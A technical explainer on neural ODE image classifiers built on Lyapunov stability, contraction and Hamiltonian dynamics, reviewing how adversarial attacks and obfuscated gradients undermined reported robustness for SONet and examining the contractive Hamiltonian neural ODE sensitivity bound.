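# Lyapunov-stable and contractive neural ODE classifiers and how they hold up under attack

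## Neural ODE classifiers, stability and how robustness is tested

In a neural ODE classifier, an ordinary differential equation (ODE) replaces some of the fixed layers that an image passes through in a conventional neural network. The equation is a learned rule for how a vector of numbers changes over time. The classifier solves the equation and predicts the class from the vector's value at the end time. *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Chen, Rubanova and colleagues, 2018) introduced the design.

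Researchers study these networks partly because they may resist adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a network misclassifies them. The stability theory of differential equations, founded by the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov in 1892, describes when small disturbances die out. Several research groups have built classifiers around stable equations and reported high accuracy under attack. How reliable those results are depends on the mathematics of the equation and, at least as much, on how hard the testers tried to fool the network.

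### From image to class

The classifier has three parts. A feature extractor h, usually a convolutional network, turns the image x into a starting state z(0) = h(x), which is a list of numbers. The state then moves according to

dz/dt = f(z)

where f is itself a small neural network with learned weights. The motion lasts from time 0 to the integration time T. A final layer reads z(T) and gives each class a score, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. Kang, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks*, use exactly this layout in their design, SODEF. Some other designs let f change with time as well.

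A computer usually has to solve such an equation approximately, by moving the state in small steps. The simplest recipe is Euler's method, which with step size s computes

z(t + s) = z(t) + s f(z(t)).

Residual networks, a standard family of image classifiers, consist of blocks that add a learned correction to their input, so that z becomes z + f(z). This is an Euler step with s = 1. Chen and colleagues took the limit of more layers and smaller steps, which gives the differential equation. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, their model had a test error of 0.42%, compared with 0.41% for a residual network with nearly three times as many weights.

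Chen and colleagues used a general-purpose solver instead of Euler's method. The solver estimates its own error and adjusts its steps to keep that error within a chosen tolerance, so the number of times it evaluates f can differ between images. To train the network, they needed gradients, which give the direction in which to change each weight to reduce the network's error. They computed these with the adjoint method, which solves a second differential equation backwards in time without retracing every step of the forward solution. An attacker also needs gradients, but with respect to the image instead of the weights, and has to compute them through the same solver.

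### Equilibria, stability and basins

The equation dz/dt = -z, where z is a single number, illustrates most of the theory. Its solution is z(t) = z(0) exp(-t). Two solutions that start 0.1 apart are 0.1 exp(-T) apart at time T, which is about 0.037 when T = 1 and 0.0007 when T = 5.

An equilibrium is a state where f(z) = 0, so the state does not change. In the example it is z = 0. An equilibrium is Lyapunov stable if, for every distance ε > 0, there is a starting distance δ > 0 such that any state that begins within δ of the equilibrium always stays within ε of it. The disturbance need not shrink. Under the equation dz/dt = 0, nothing ever moves, so every state is Lyapunov stable, but a disturbance of 0.1 remains 0.1. Kang and colleagues point out that such an ODE gives no protection against perturbed inputs.

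Asymptotic stability also requires nearby states to converge to the equilibrium over time. The literature uses these terms loosely. Kang and colleagues use "Lyapunov-stable" to mean that every eigenvalue of the Jacobian (the matrix of partial derivatives of f) has a negative real part at the equilibrium, which implies the stronger property of asymptotic stability. In the running example, the Jacobian is the number -1.

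Real classifiers have several classes, so one attracting point may not be enough. The equation dz/dt = z - z³ has two, at -1 and 1, and an unstable equilibrium at 0 that nearby states move away from. Every positive starting state flows to 1 and every negative one to -1. The set of starting states that flow to a stable equilibrium is its basin of attraction, so the basins here are the positive and the negative numbers. If each stable equilibrium stands for a class, a disturbance that moves the starting state from 0.9 to 0.8 leaves the class unchanged, but one of the same size that moves it from 0.05 to -0.05 sends the state to the wrong class. In the second case, the gap between the disturbed and undisturbed states grows from 0.1 towards 2.

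One can prove stability without solving the equation by finding a Lyapunov function V. This is a non-negative function of the state that is zero only at the equilibrium and decreases along every trajectory, much as friction reduces the energy of a swinging weight. For dz/dt = -z, one can take V = z²/2. The chain rule gives dV/dt = z · (-z) = -z², which is negative everywhere except at the equilibrium, so every trajectory converges to zero.

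### Contraction and Hamiltonian dynamics

Contraction is a statement about pairs of trajectories, whether or not an equilibrium exists. In the definition that Zakwan, Xu and Ferrari-Trecate (2022), in *Robust Classification using Contractive Hamiltonian Neural ODEs*, adopt, a system is contractive if there are a constant C > 0 and a rate ρ > 0 such that

distance at time t ≤ C exp(-ρt) × distance at time 0

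for any two solutions. The running example satisfies this with C = 1 and ρ = 1. Tsukamoto, Chung and Slotine (2021), in *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control*, give a test that applies to nonlinear equations. In its simplest form, one averages the Jacobian with its own transpose and checks that the largest eigenvalue of the result is at most -ρ at every state. Their example dx/dt = -x + exp(t) passes with rate 1. Its solutions all run off to infinity, but they run together.

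Tsukamoto and colleagues note that if f does not depend on time, all trajectories of a contracting system converge to one equilibrium. A classifier's designer therefore has to choose between giving each class its own attracting point and making the dynamics contract everywhere. Dynamics with several attracting points, such as dz/dt = z - z³, cannot contract everywhere because they have to pull apart the states on either side of a basin boundary. If the dynamics do contract everywhere, inputs from all classes move toward the same point, and the final layer has to tell them apart at a finite T by whatever differences remain. Zakwan and colleagues acknowledge that contraction may limit what a neural ODE can express, and regard some loss of expressiveness as necessary for robustness.

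Hamiltonian dynamics are motion that an energy function H drives. Zakwan and colleagues write them as

dz/dt = (J - R) ∇H(z)

where ∇H is the gradient of the energy. The matrix J is antisymmetric (equal to minus its own transpose) and moves energy around without changing the total. The matrix R is symmetric with no negative eigenvalues and supplies the damping. The energy changes at the rate -∇Hᵀ R ∇H, which is never positive. Without damping the energy stays constant and a disturbance may circulate for ever. With damping the system loses energy, and H can serve as a Lyapunov function. Setting H = z²/2, J = 0 and R = 1 gives dz/dt = -z again.

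Haber and Ruthotto (2017), in *Stable Architectures for Deep Neural Networks*, compared three of these behaviours in small residual networks, each with ten identical layers, a step size of 0.1 and a two-dimensional state. When both eigenvalues of the weight matrix were 2, two points that started close together moved rapidly away in opposite directions. When both were -2, the points collected at the origin. An antisymmetric matrix, with eigenvalues i and -i, rotated the points and preserved their distances. Haber and Ruthotto did not recommend the contracting network, warning that it erases the differences between inputs and that the gradients needed for training vanish too.

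They also gave the condition for Euler's method with step size s to preserve the stability of its equation: |1 + sλ| ≤ 1 for every eigenvalue λ of the Jacobian. For dz/dt = -z, where λ = -1, the step size must not exceed 2. A step of 0.1 multiplies a disturbance by 0.9, close to the exact factor exp(-0.1). A step of 3 multiplies it by -2, so the disturbance doubles at every step even though the equation is stable. A theorem about the differential equation applies to its numerical solution only if the solver follows the equation closely enough.

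### What the designers hope for

All the designs rely on the hope, which Kang and colleagues state directly, that the state starting from a slightly perturbed image will flow to the same place as the state starting from the clean one. The final layer would then receive nearly the same z(T) in both cases and return the same class. This idea predates the term "neural ODE". *Reversible Architectures for Arbitrarily Deep Residual Neural Networks* (2017) already described a network with unstable forward propagation as highly sensitive to image noise and adversarial attacks, and called stability necessary but not sufficient for good generalisation.

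A stable ODE is not enough to make a classifier robust. An attacker changes the image x, but theorems about the ODE start from z(0) = h(x), so they don't prevent the feature extractor h from turning a tiny change in the pixels into a large change in the starting state. The perturbed state must also be in the same basin of attraction as the clean one, and the integration time T must be long enough for the two to converge. Researchers test whether a trained network meets these conditions on real images by attacking it.

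### The attacker's limits

Without limits, an attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. In their guide to testing defences, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) therefore ask every defender to specify a threat model, meaning what the attacker wants, knows and may change. They say testers should assume a white-box attacker, who has the complete design and all the weights, because nobody can count on keeping a defence secret.

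Two limits on the size of the change are most common. An l-infinity limit of ε means that no pixel value may change by more than ε. An l2 limit applies to the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual limits are 8/255 for l-infinity and 0.5 for l2, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. Each image has 3,072 values. The l-infinity limit lets an attacker change every value by about 0.031, while the l2 limit allows a change of 0.5 in one value or about 0.009 in all of them.

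Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier gets right under every change within the limit. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko et al., 2020) explains that computing it exactly is intractable in general, and NP-hard even for single-layer networks. Testers therefore run attacks and measure the share of images still classified correctly. This gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a better attack might have caused more errors. Certification gives a lower bound by proving that no permitted change alters an image's predicted class.

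RobustBench introduced a public leaderboard of the same name that ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under a standard set of attacks. For comparison, the leaderboard includes one normally trained network, which classifies 94.78% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly but has a robust accuracy of 0.0% at l-infinity 8/255. The top entries rely on adversarial training, in which developers attack the network throughout training and train it to classify the attacked images correctly.

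### The attacks

Most attacks use the gradient of the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's output is. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image and, in a single step, moves every pixel value by ε in whichever direction raises the loss.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats FGSM's gradient step several times with a smaller step size. If a step takes the image outside the permitted limit, PGD moves it back inside before the next step. Papers often add the number of steps to the name, so PGD-20 takes 20 steps. Because PGD recomputes the gradient at each step, it should do at least as well as FGSM, provided that the gradients point in useful directions.

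The Carlini-Wagner (CW) attack looks for the smallest change to the input that causes an error. It replaces the usual cross-entropy loss with a margin, the gap between the score of the correct class and the best score among the others. This can decide whether the attack succeeds, because when a network is extremely confident, its cross-entropy is almost zero and rounding can wipe out the gradient, while the margin still has a slope. Many later papers run PGD on the margin loss and call that CW as well.

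SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation) is slow, but it uses only the network's outputs, so it works even when the network's gradients are missing or wrong. It adds a small random pattern to the image, subtracts the same pattern from the original image, and compares the losses of the two results. The difference shows whether moving along the pattern helps the attack, and averaging over many patterns gives a usable direction.

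AutoAttack, the standard test on RobustBench, runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to break:

- a version of PGD that sets its own step sizes (APGD), with the cross-entropy loss;
- APGD again, with a margin loss that stays the same when all the class scores grow or shrink by a common factor;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that reaches a chosen wrong class;
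- Square Attack, a black-box method, meaning that it uses the network's outputs but not its weights or gradients.

In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the changed images on a substitute network and then tries them on the target. For a neural ODE classifier, an obvious substitute is the static model, which is the same classifier without the ODE layer. The attacker then never computes a gradient through the ODE layer, so the layer's effect on gradients is irrelevant.

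An adaptive attack is one designed for a particular defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) develops such attacks for thirteen published defences. Each attack is based on hypotheses, drawn from the defence's paper and source code, about why the original tests might have missed a weakness. One common tool is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner introduced in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). BPDA runs the real network forwards, but when computing gradients it replaces a layer that is hard to differentiate with a smooth approximation, often the identity.

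### Why a failed attack proves nothing

One working attack is enough to break a defence, but to show that the defence is robust, the defender would have to rule out every attack, including those nobody has invented yet. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" for this reason. An attack may fail because the network is robust or because the attack is poor, and the accuracy figure alone does not show which.

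Tests with random noise are weaker still. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails on one random input in a billion. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of finding any failure, whereas an attacker would search for a failing input deliberately.

Defences have often looked strong because their gradients were obfuscated, meaning useless to an attacker even though adversarial examples exist nearby. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences whose designers had reported white-box robustness at one 2018 conference without proving it. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. The other two defences used adversarial training.

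Papers continued to overestimate the robustness of their defences after 2018. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) retested nine newer defences that run an iterative computation on each input, including SODEF, and found that each was less robust than its original paper had reported. The robustness of one method, which cleans up each image before classifying it, fell from a reported 51.02% to 3.7%.

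### Signs of obfuscated gradients

Athalye and colleagues distinguish three causes of obfuscated gradients. Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect, because an operation has no derivative or because of numerical error. Stochastic gradients come from randomness in the defence. Vanishing or exploding gradients arise in very deep computations. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook that repeats the classification, associates them with defences that repeatedly feed the output of one network evaluation into the next. A neural ODE solver does this, and in the running example the factor exp(-T) that shrinks a disturbance also shrinks the attacker's gradient.

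The 2018 paper also lists five symptoms that should make a tester suspicious:

- One-step attacks such as FGSM succeed more often than iterative ones such as PGD.
- Black-box attacks, including transfer attacks, succeed more often than white-box ones, although the white-box attacker knows strictly more.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images.
- Random sampling within the limit finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none.
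- A larger limit does not make the attack more successful.

Carlini and colleagues gave a similar warning in their 2019 guide and added that running existing attacks at their default settings is not enough. A result that changes greatly when the attack uses more steps or a different loss is also suspect, because it reflects the attack more than the network. In *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients* (2020), Huang, Yu and colleagues found this pattern in their own neural ODE, which withstood PGD but not CW or SPSA.

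RobustBench has turned one of the symptoms into an automatic check. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers the robust accuracy left by the white-box attacks by more than 0.2 points. For one defence, based on an unusual activation function, Square Attack lowered it by more than ten points. AutoAttack as a whole cut that defence's robust accuracy from the published 52.4% to 18.50%. When Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack with thirty restarts instead of one, robust accuracy fell to 7.40%.

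The symptoms are good evidence that something is wrong with a test, but a defence that shows none of them may still not be robust. Athalye and colleagues said from the start that the list might not cover every case. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, found that researchers had nonetheless begun to treat it as a sufficient test. They argued, focusing on defences that inject random noise, that it cannot be conclusive.

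## SONet: a provably stable block that its own authors broke

Before anyone built stability into these networks, Yan, Du and colleagues found in *On Robustness of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* that plain neural ODE classifiers withstood perturbed images better than conventional convolutional networks. Adversarial training still worked much better. Huang and colleagues tried to close that gap by changing only the form of the equation, without training on attacked images. They called their design SONet, for stabilized neural ODE network, circulated it in 2020 and published it in 2022. SONet did better under attack than an adversarially trained network in their first experiments, but they broke it in later ones.

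### Two coupled states

SONet is a stack of blocks, and each block solves its own differential equation. The state has two parts, x and z, and each drives the other:

dz/dt = σ(W₁x - γz)

dx/dt = σ(W₂z - γx), with W₂ = -W₁ᵀ

Here σ is an activation function, a nonlinear function applied to each number separately. W₁ is a learned weight matrix, and W₂ is its negative transpose. The constant γ adds damping. The block's input is the starting value of x, and its output is the final value of z.

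In the blocks that extract features, z starts as a copy of x, and W₁ is a convolution. In the last block, z has one entry per class, and every entry starts at 1 so that no class is favored. Since x and z can have different lengths, a block can turn a long list of features into ten class scores, which an ordinary neural ODE can't do. Sharing one matrix between the two equations also halves the number of weights.

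The idea of skew-symmetric (antisymmetric) weights comes from Haber and Ruthotto, who wanted to train very deep networks without exploding or vanishing gradients. In 2017 they proposed a single-state layer with an antisymmetric matrix and a damping term, and a two-state block with the matrices K and -Kᵀ. *Reversible Architectures for Arbitrarily Deep Residual Neural Networks* then used the two-state block for images, with a convolution and its transpose. Huang and colleagues proposed the block as a defence against attacks and solved it with an adaptive solver, which chooses its own step sizes.

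### The linear case

Without σ and γ, and with W₁ = 1, the equations become dx/dt = -z and dz/dt = x, so the point (x, z) circles the origin. Half its squared distance from the origin changes at the rate x · (-z) + z · x = 0, so that distance stays constant. The same cancellation happens for any W₁. The difference between two solutions of a linear system is also a solution, so the distance between any two solutions stays constant too.

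Even in this ideal case, the block therefore leaves a disturbance of 0.1 at 0.1. Damping of γ = 0.01 would shrink it by only about 1% per unit of time. On CIFAR-10, an attacker who changes all 3,072 values of an image by 0.031 shifts it by a Euclidean distance of about 1.7, and a layer that preserves length passes on the whole shift.

### The theorem and the gap in its proof

Huang and colleagues state a theorem for the full nonlinear block. If σ is strictly increasing and γ is positive and small, then for every δ > 0 there is an ε > 0 such that any two inputs within ε of each other have outputs within δ of each other, however long the equation is integrated.

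The theorem guarantees that some ε exists, but not that it is large enough to matter against an attack. The guarantee for all integration times also adds little, because the paper's recorded solver runs go only to T = 1. Over a fixed time, even an ordinary neural ODE limits how far a disturbance can grow. Celledoni, Ehrhardt and colleagues (2020) explain in *Structure preserving deep learning* that distances grow by a factor of at most exp(LT), where L is the Lipschitz constant of f, the most that f can change per unit of change in the state.

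The proof starts from the block's Jacobian, D(A - γI). D is a diagonal matrix of the slopes of σ, which are all positive, A is an antisymmetric matrix containing W₁ and -W₁ᵀ, and I is the identity matrix. Huang and colleagues correctly show that every eigenvalue of this Jacobian has a negative real part. They conclude from this that the length of the combined state (x, z) can never exceed its starting value.

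That conclusion doesn't follow. The slopes in D depend on the current state, so the Jacobian changes as the state moves, and a system with a changing Jacobian can grow even if the eigenvalues are negative at every moment. Kozachkov, Ennis and Slotine (2021), in *RNNs of RNNs*, call the claim that such eigenvalues guarantee the stability of a nonlinear system "generally false", and name Haber and Ruthotto's paper as a source of it. Haber and Ruthotto had added the condition that the weights change slowly, and pointed readers to a more accurate criterion. But in a nonlinear block, D can change quickly even if the weights are constant. *Anti-Symmetric DGN* (2022), which applies antisymmetric weights to graph data, explicitly states the necessary assumption that the Jacobian doesn't change significantly over time.

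The second gap is that the proof bounds the length of one solution, while the theorem concerns the distance between two. A bound on length implies a bound on distance in a linear system, but not necessarily in a nonlinear one. Celledoni and colleagues note that even with an antisymmetric matrix, the slopes of the activation function can make nearby solutions move apart, and that a small amount of damping may not prevent this.

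### A counterexample

The following example, worked out here and not taken from the literature, shows that the bound on the length is false. Let W₁ = 1, γ = 0 and σ = tanh, a strictly increasing function that levels off at -1 and 1. The equations are

dx/dt = -tanh z

dz/dt = tanh x.

At the state (1, 3), half the squared length changes at the rate

-1 · tanh 3 + 3 · tanh 1 ≈ -0.995 + 2.285 = 1.29.

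The rate is positive, so the state is getting longer. In the linear version, the two terms would be -3 and 3 and would cancel, but here tanh shrinks the larger number much more than the smaller one. The theorem requires some damping, but a small amount isn't enough to make the bound hold, since the rate is still about 1.25 with γ = 0.01.

Without damping, ln cosh x + ln cosh z stays constant and works like an energy. The state moves around the origin on a closed curve that is not a circle. If it starts at (1, 3), its length rises from 3.16 to about 3.44 at (0, 3.44), then begins to fall.

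This energy also shows that part of the stability claim is true. If γ is positive and we apply the same function to the two inputs of tanh instead of to x and z, it decreases at a rate of γ((dx/dt)² + (dz/dt)²). It is therefore a Lyapunov function, and every state eventually settles at the equilibrium, although distances may grow on the way.

At γ = 0 the argument fails, and in this example the theorem's conclusion is also false. Wider orbits take longer to complete, so two states that start close together on different orbits slowly drift out of step until they are on opposite sides of the origin. Huang and colleagues set γ to 0 in their experiments unless stated otherwise. Their architecture diagram also includes a normalisation step inside the block that is not in the theorem's equation. The networks they tested therefore had no proof of stability, although the drift would be small over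 an integration time of 1. Zakwan and colleagues later used damped Hamiltonian dynamics for which they could prove contraction.

### The first tests

The baseline was ResNet10, a ten-layer residual network. Huang and colleagues made SONet by replacing all its main parts with their stable blocks. They also built a hybrid, SOBlock, by replacing only the first layer. They trained both networks on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, then attacked them with l-infinity changes of up to 0.031. For comparison, they trained ResNet10 with TRADES, an adversarial training method that also penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. They set the penalty's weight to 1 or 6.

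The table shows the accuracy of the wider versions of these networks, which have 64 channels, in both rounds of tests.

| Network | Clean | PGD-20 | PGD-1000 | CW | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SONet | 89.36% | 61.62% | 24.25% | 11.20% | 15.10% |
| SOBlock | 91.57% | 62.35% | 55.43% | 0% | 11.68% |
| ResNet10 with TRADES, weight 1 | 82.74% | 37.64% | 35.78% | 35.78% | 69.97% |
| ResNet10 with TRADES, weight 6 | 76.29% | 45.24% | 44.70% | 39.77% | 65.97% |

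The first round used the two PGD attacks. Under PGD-20, SOBlock was 17 points more accurate than the stronger TRADES network, and on clean images it was 15 points more accurate. Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy somewhat, so a normally trained network that was more accurate on both measures would have been a major advance. With l2 changes of up to 0.5, SOBlock scored 64.70% under PGD-20, compared with 57.28% and 58.97% for the two TRADES networks.

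The 1,000-step results already gave reason for doubt. Going from 20 to 1,000 steps lowered SONet's robust accuracy by 37 points, but lowered the stronger TRADES network's by only half a point. SONet's large drop means PGD-20 stopped long before finding the changes that fool the network, and nothing suggests that 1,000 steps were enough either. Huang and colleagues nevertheless described the remaining 24.25% robust accuracy as non-trivial.

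SOBlock's success is also hard to explain by stability. All its layers after the first are ordinary layers that can amplify a disturbance, yet it did more than twice as well under PGD-1000 as SONet, which has stable blocks throughout. Huang and colleagues called this result surprising.

### CW and SPSA

In the second round, the CW attack fooled SOBlock on every image, so its robust accuracy at this perturbation limit is zero. SONet kept 11.20% accuracy, and a narrower version with 32 channels fell to zero. The TRADES networks were only a few points less accurate than under PGD-20.

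SPSA, a black-box attack, cut accuracy to 11.68% on SOBlock and 15.10% on SONet, even though Huang and colleagues gave it only 20 iterations with 32 samples each. The TRADES networks still classified about 66% to 70% of the images correctly under SPSA, far more than under PGD, a white-box attack. White-box attacks are normally the stronger kind, but SOBlock kept 55.43% accuracy under a thousand steps of PGD, far more than under SPSA. A black-box attack that beats a white-box one is a standard symptom of obfuscated gradients, and Huang and colleagues themselves concluded that gradient masking had given "a false sense of adversarial robustness".

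### Changing the solver

To find the cause, Huang and colleagues trained SOBlock again with different solvers, this time within a much larger residual network. Euler's method and RK4, which is more accurate and evaluates f four times per step, both used a fixed step size of 1. The other three solvers, Bosh3, adaptive Heun and the DOPRI5 solver from the earlier tests, were adaptive. They also tested a plain neural ODE without skew-symmetric weights, labelled ODENet in the paper.

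| Network | Solver | PGD-20 | PGD-1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOBlock | Euler, fixed step | 0% | 0% |
| SOBlock | RK4, fixed step | 0% | 0% |
| SOBlock | DOPRI5, tolerance 0.1 | 71.20% | 63.20% |
| SOBlock | DOPRI5, tolerance 0.01 | 64.66% | 46.40% |
| SOBlock | DOPRI5, tolerance 0.001 | 63.87% | 46.20% |
| ODENet | Euler, fixed step | 0% | 0% |
| ODENet | RK4, fixed step | 0% | 0% |
| ODENet | DOPRI5, tolerance 0.1 | 42.69% | 13.14% |
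| ODENet | DOPRI5, tolerance 0.001 | 36.19% | 7.75% |

With adaptive solvers, SOBlock's accuracy under PGD was between 45% and 71%. With fixed steps it was zero, although clean accuracy stayed above 92%. ODENet followed the same pattern, so whatever hindered PGD came with the adaptive solver and can't be due to the skew-symmetric weights.

*Towards Natural Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (2020) treats neural ODEs as naturally robust and attributes the weakness of residual networks to their step size of 1, since the paper's error bound holds only when steps are very small. That could be a more favourable explanation for why a solver with smaller steps does better under PGD, but it can't explain why SOBlock, with an adaptive solver, then scored 0% under CW.

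However, each solver in the comparison had its own newly trained network, so the attacks faced different weights as well as different ways of computing gradients. A fixed step of 1 also covers the whole integration time, which makes Euler's method little more than an ordinary residual layer. A cleaner experiment would train one network with an adaptive solver, compute the attack through a fixed-step copy with the same weights, and test the attacked images on the original.

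### How step sizes disturb gradients

At each step, DOPRI5 calculates the next state with a fourth-order and a fifth-order formula. It divides the difference between the two results by an allowance based on the tolerance to get an error score. If the score is at most 1, the solver accepts the step. Otherwise it retries with a smaller step. It chooses the next step size by multiplying the current one by (1/error score)^(1/5) and a safety factor. For example, an error score of 32 would halve the step size before the safety factor is applied.

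The step sizes therefore depend on the image. When an attacker changes a pixel, the starting state changes, and the times at which the solver evaluates f may change too. The output can even jump slightly if the solver now rejects a step it had barely accepted. A gradient that treats the step sizes as constant omits both effects.

Computing the gradient through the whole step-size search is also awkward. *Adaptive Checkpoint Adjoint Method for Gradient Estimation in Neural ODE* (2020) explains that the solver may try many step sizes before accepting one, so including the rejected attempts makes the computation very deep and mostly redundant. The adjoint method avoids this, but its backward path may differ from the solver's forward path, which introduces error into the gradient.

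Huang and colleagues recorded the steps that DOPRI5 took through ODENet during a PGD attack. At a tolerance of 0.1, the solver crossed the interval from 0 to 1 in two steps. The first step ended at 0.262 after one iteration of the attack, at 0.253 after 100 and at 0.244 after 1,000. At a tolerance of 0.001, the end of the first step moved from 0.097 to 0.094, and by iteration 1,000 the solver had added a step. In slides for a talk about the paper, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2021) argued that these changes hinder PGD because each iteration computes its gradient with a slightly different set of steps.

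Attackers can easily cause such changes. *Efficient Certified Training and Robustness Verification of Neural ODEs* (2023) describes an attack designed only to alter the steps of an adaptive solver. On MNIST, it succeeded on 98.9% of images against normally trained networks at ε = 0.1, and on 99.3% against adversarially trained ones.

Changing steps may not explain all of SOBlock's apparent robustness. If they did, tightening the tolerance should push accuracy under PGD towards zero. With DOPRI5, accuracy fell but was still 46.20% at the strictest tolerance. With Bosh3, it rose from 52.84% to 59.74% and then fell to 55.31% as the tolerance tightened.

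CW complicates this further because it also computes gradients through the same solver. It fooled the network on every image, so those gradients still contained enough information for an attack. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to CW's margin loss, which they consider less sensitive than the cross-entropy loss in their PGD attack. Overconfidence could also have wiped out the cross-entropy gradient, which can happen with any solver. Running PGD with a margin loss on the same network would help separate the two explanations.

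### How far the result reaches

The tests show that the PGD figures for SONet and SOBlock were badly misleading. Both models failed under two different attacks. The TRADES networks kept most or some of their accuracy under the same attacks, so the failure was not due to an unreasonably large attack limit.

Huang and colleagues also conclude that the robustness of ODE-based networks in general comes mainly from obfuscated gradients in adaptive solvers. Their evidence for this broader claim is thinner, because they report CW and SPSA results for SONet and SOBlock but not for ODENet, all on CIFAR-10. It is better stated as a possibility, as the paper's title does with "might".

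The experiments are even weaker evidence about other kinds of stability. With γ = 0, SONet has no attracting point for each class and does not contract, so nothing forces a disturbance to die out. A design with either property could be more robust, or PGD could fail against it for another reason, since strongly attracting dynamics can make gradients vanish even when the step size is fixed.

In *Stable neural networks and connections to continuous dynamical systems*, Ehrhardt, Murari and Sherry (2025) treat Hamiltonian networks mainly as a way to keep gradients usable in training. For robust classification, they turn to the Lipschitz constant L of the whole classifier, from pixels to class scores. If m is the gap between the two highest scores for an image, no change with a Euclidean length below m/(2L) can alter the predicted class. With a gap of 1 and L = 1, the image is safe from every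 change shorter than 0.5, regardless of the attack or solver. Huang and colleagues did not calculate this constant for SONet.

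## Contractive Hamiltonian neural ODEs: a sensitivity bound tested on noise

In 2022, Zakwan and colleagues added damping, which SONet's tested blocks lacked, to a Hamiltonian equation and calculated how much damping makes any two trajectories converge. They proved a limit on how strongly the final state z(T) of the resulting contractive Hamiltonian neural ODE (CH-NODE) can depend on the starting state z(0). They tested it on digits with random noise and left adversarial attacks to future work.

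### The equation

The energy of a state z in CH-NODE is

H(z) = Σ ln cosh(Kz + b) + ½ zᵀ(LᵀL + κI)z

where the sum runs over the entries of Kz + b. K and L are learned matrices, b is a learned vector, and κ is a small positive constant. The first term belongs to the tanh activation used in the experiments. The second is a bowl that rises in every direction, whatever weights the network learns. The state moves according to

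dz/dt = (J - γI)∇H(z), with ∇H(z) = Kᵀ tanh(Kz + b) + (LᵀL + κI)z.

This is the general Hamiltonian form with a constant J and R = γI, so a larger γ means stronger damping. In the experiments, J splits the state into two halves that drive each other, like the position and velocity of a pendulum.

Setting γ, κ and L to zero gives a Hamiltonian deep neural network (H-DNN), an earlier design that Xu and Ferrari-Trecate helped develop to keep gradients from vanishing during training. *Adversarial Robustness in Graph Neural Networks* (2023) also uses undamped Hamiltonian dynamics and relies on energy conservation to keep the state bounded. Boundedness is a weaker property than contraction because bounded states can still drift apart.

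### How much damping is enough

Let v be a very small gap between two trajectories. It changes according to dv/dt = (J - γI)Mv, where M is the matrix of second derivatives of H, which measures how sharply the energy curves in each direction. Without J, the gap would always shrink, because the energy curves upwards everywhere. If the curvature were the same in all directions, J would only rotate the gap. With uneven curvature, J can also stretch the gap, and the damping has to outweigh this stretching for the gap to shrink.

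The curvature always lies between two numbers:

c₁ = κ + smallest eigenvalue of LᵀL

c₂ = κ + largest eigenvalue of LᵀL + largest eigenvalue of KᵀK

Let α = (c₂ - c₁)/(c₂ + c₁), which is 0 for uniform curvature and close to 1 for very uneven curvature. Zakwan and colleagues prove that the dynamics contract if

γ ≥ ‖J‖ √((α² + ε)/(1 - α² - ε))

for some ε > 0 that keeps the denominator positive. Here ‖J‖ is the largest factor by which J can lengthen a vector, which is 1 in the experiments. Since κ is positive, α stays below 1, so a suitable γ exists for any weights.

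The weights change during training, so γ has to change with them. Each training iteration computes the loss with the current γ, updates the weights by ordinary backpropagation, recalculates c₁ and c₂, and then resets γ and ε. Zakwan and colleagues have no proof that this converges, though it always did in their experiments. They point out that stopping at any iteration still gives a contractive network.

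### The sensitivity bound

The main result limits the matrix of derivatives of the final state with respect to the starting state:

‖∂z(T)/∂z(0)‖ ≤ exp(-ρT/2), with ρ = εβ(γ² + ‖J‖²)/γ and β = (c₁ + c₂)/2.

The right-hand side is below 1, so the ODE can't enlarge a disturbance of z(0).

The published proof uses a matrix inequality, but a shorter argument leads to the same condition. Write M = βI + X, where β is the midpoint of the curvature range and X multiplies the length of a vector by at most αβ. The uniform part βI shrinks the gap at the rate γβ, since J doesn't change its length. The uneven part X, combined with J - γI, can lengthen the gap at a rate of at most αβ√(γ² + ‖J‖²). The gap therefore shrinks at a rate of at least

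β(γ - α√(γ² + ‖J‖²)).

This is positive when γ > ‖J‖α/√(1 - α²), which is the damping condition as ε approaches 0. The rate is at least ρ/2, so the bound follows.

Backpropagation multiplies gradients by the same kind of derivative matrix, so the bound also rules out exploding gradients. Zakwan and colleagues checked this with a 16-layer network on a two-dimensional problem, using Euler steps of 0.000625. The matrix's norm stayed between 0.32 and 1 throughout training.

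### Limits of the bound

For the MNIST experiments, Zakwan and colleagues set L to zero and κ to 0.0004. With L = 0, the guaranteed rate ρ/2 is always smaller than γκ, because tanh flattens out for large inputs and only the κ term then curves the energy. If the largest eigenvalue of KᵀK is 1, the theorem requires a γ of about 25. Even with γ = 50, it guarantees only that a disturbance shrinks by about 2% over the 12-layer network's integration time of 1.2. Real trajectories may converge much faster than this guaranteed rate.

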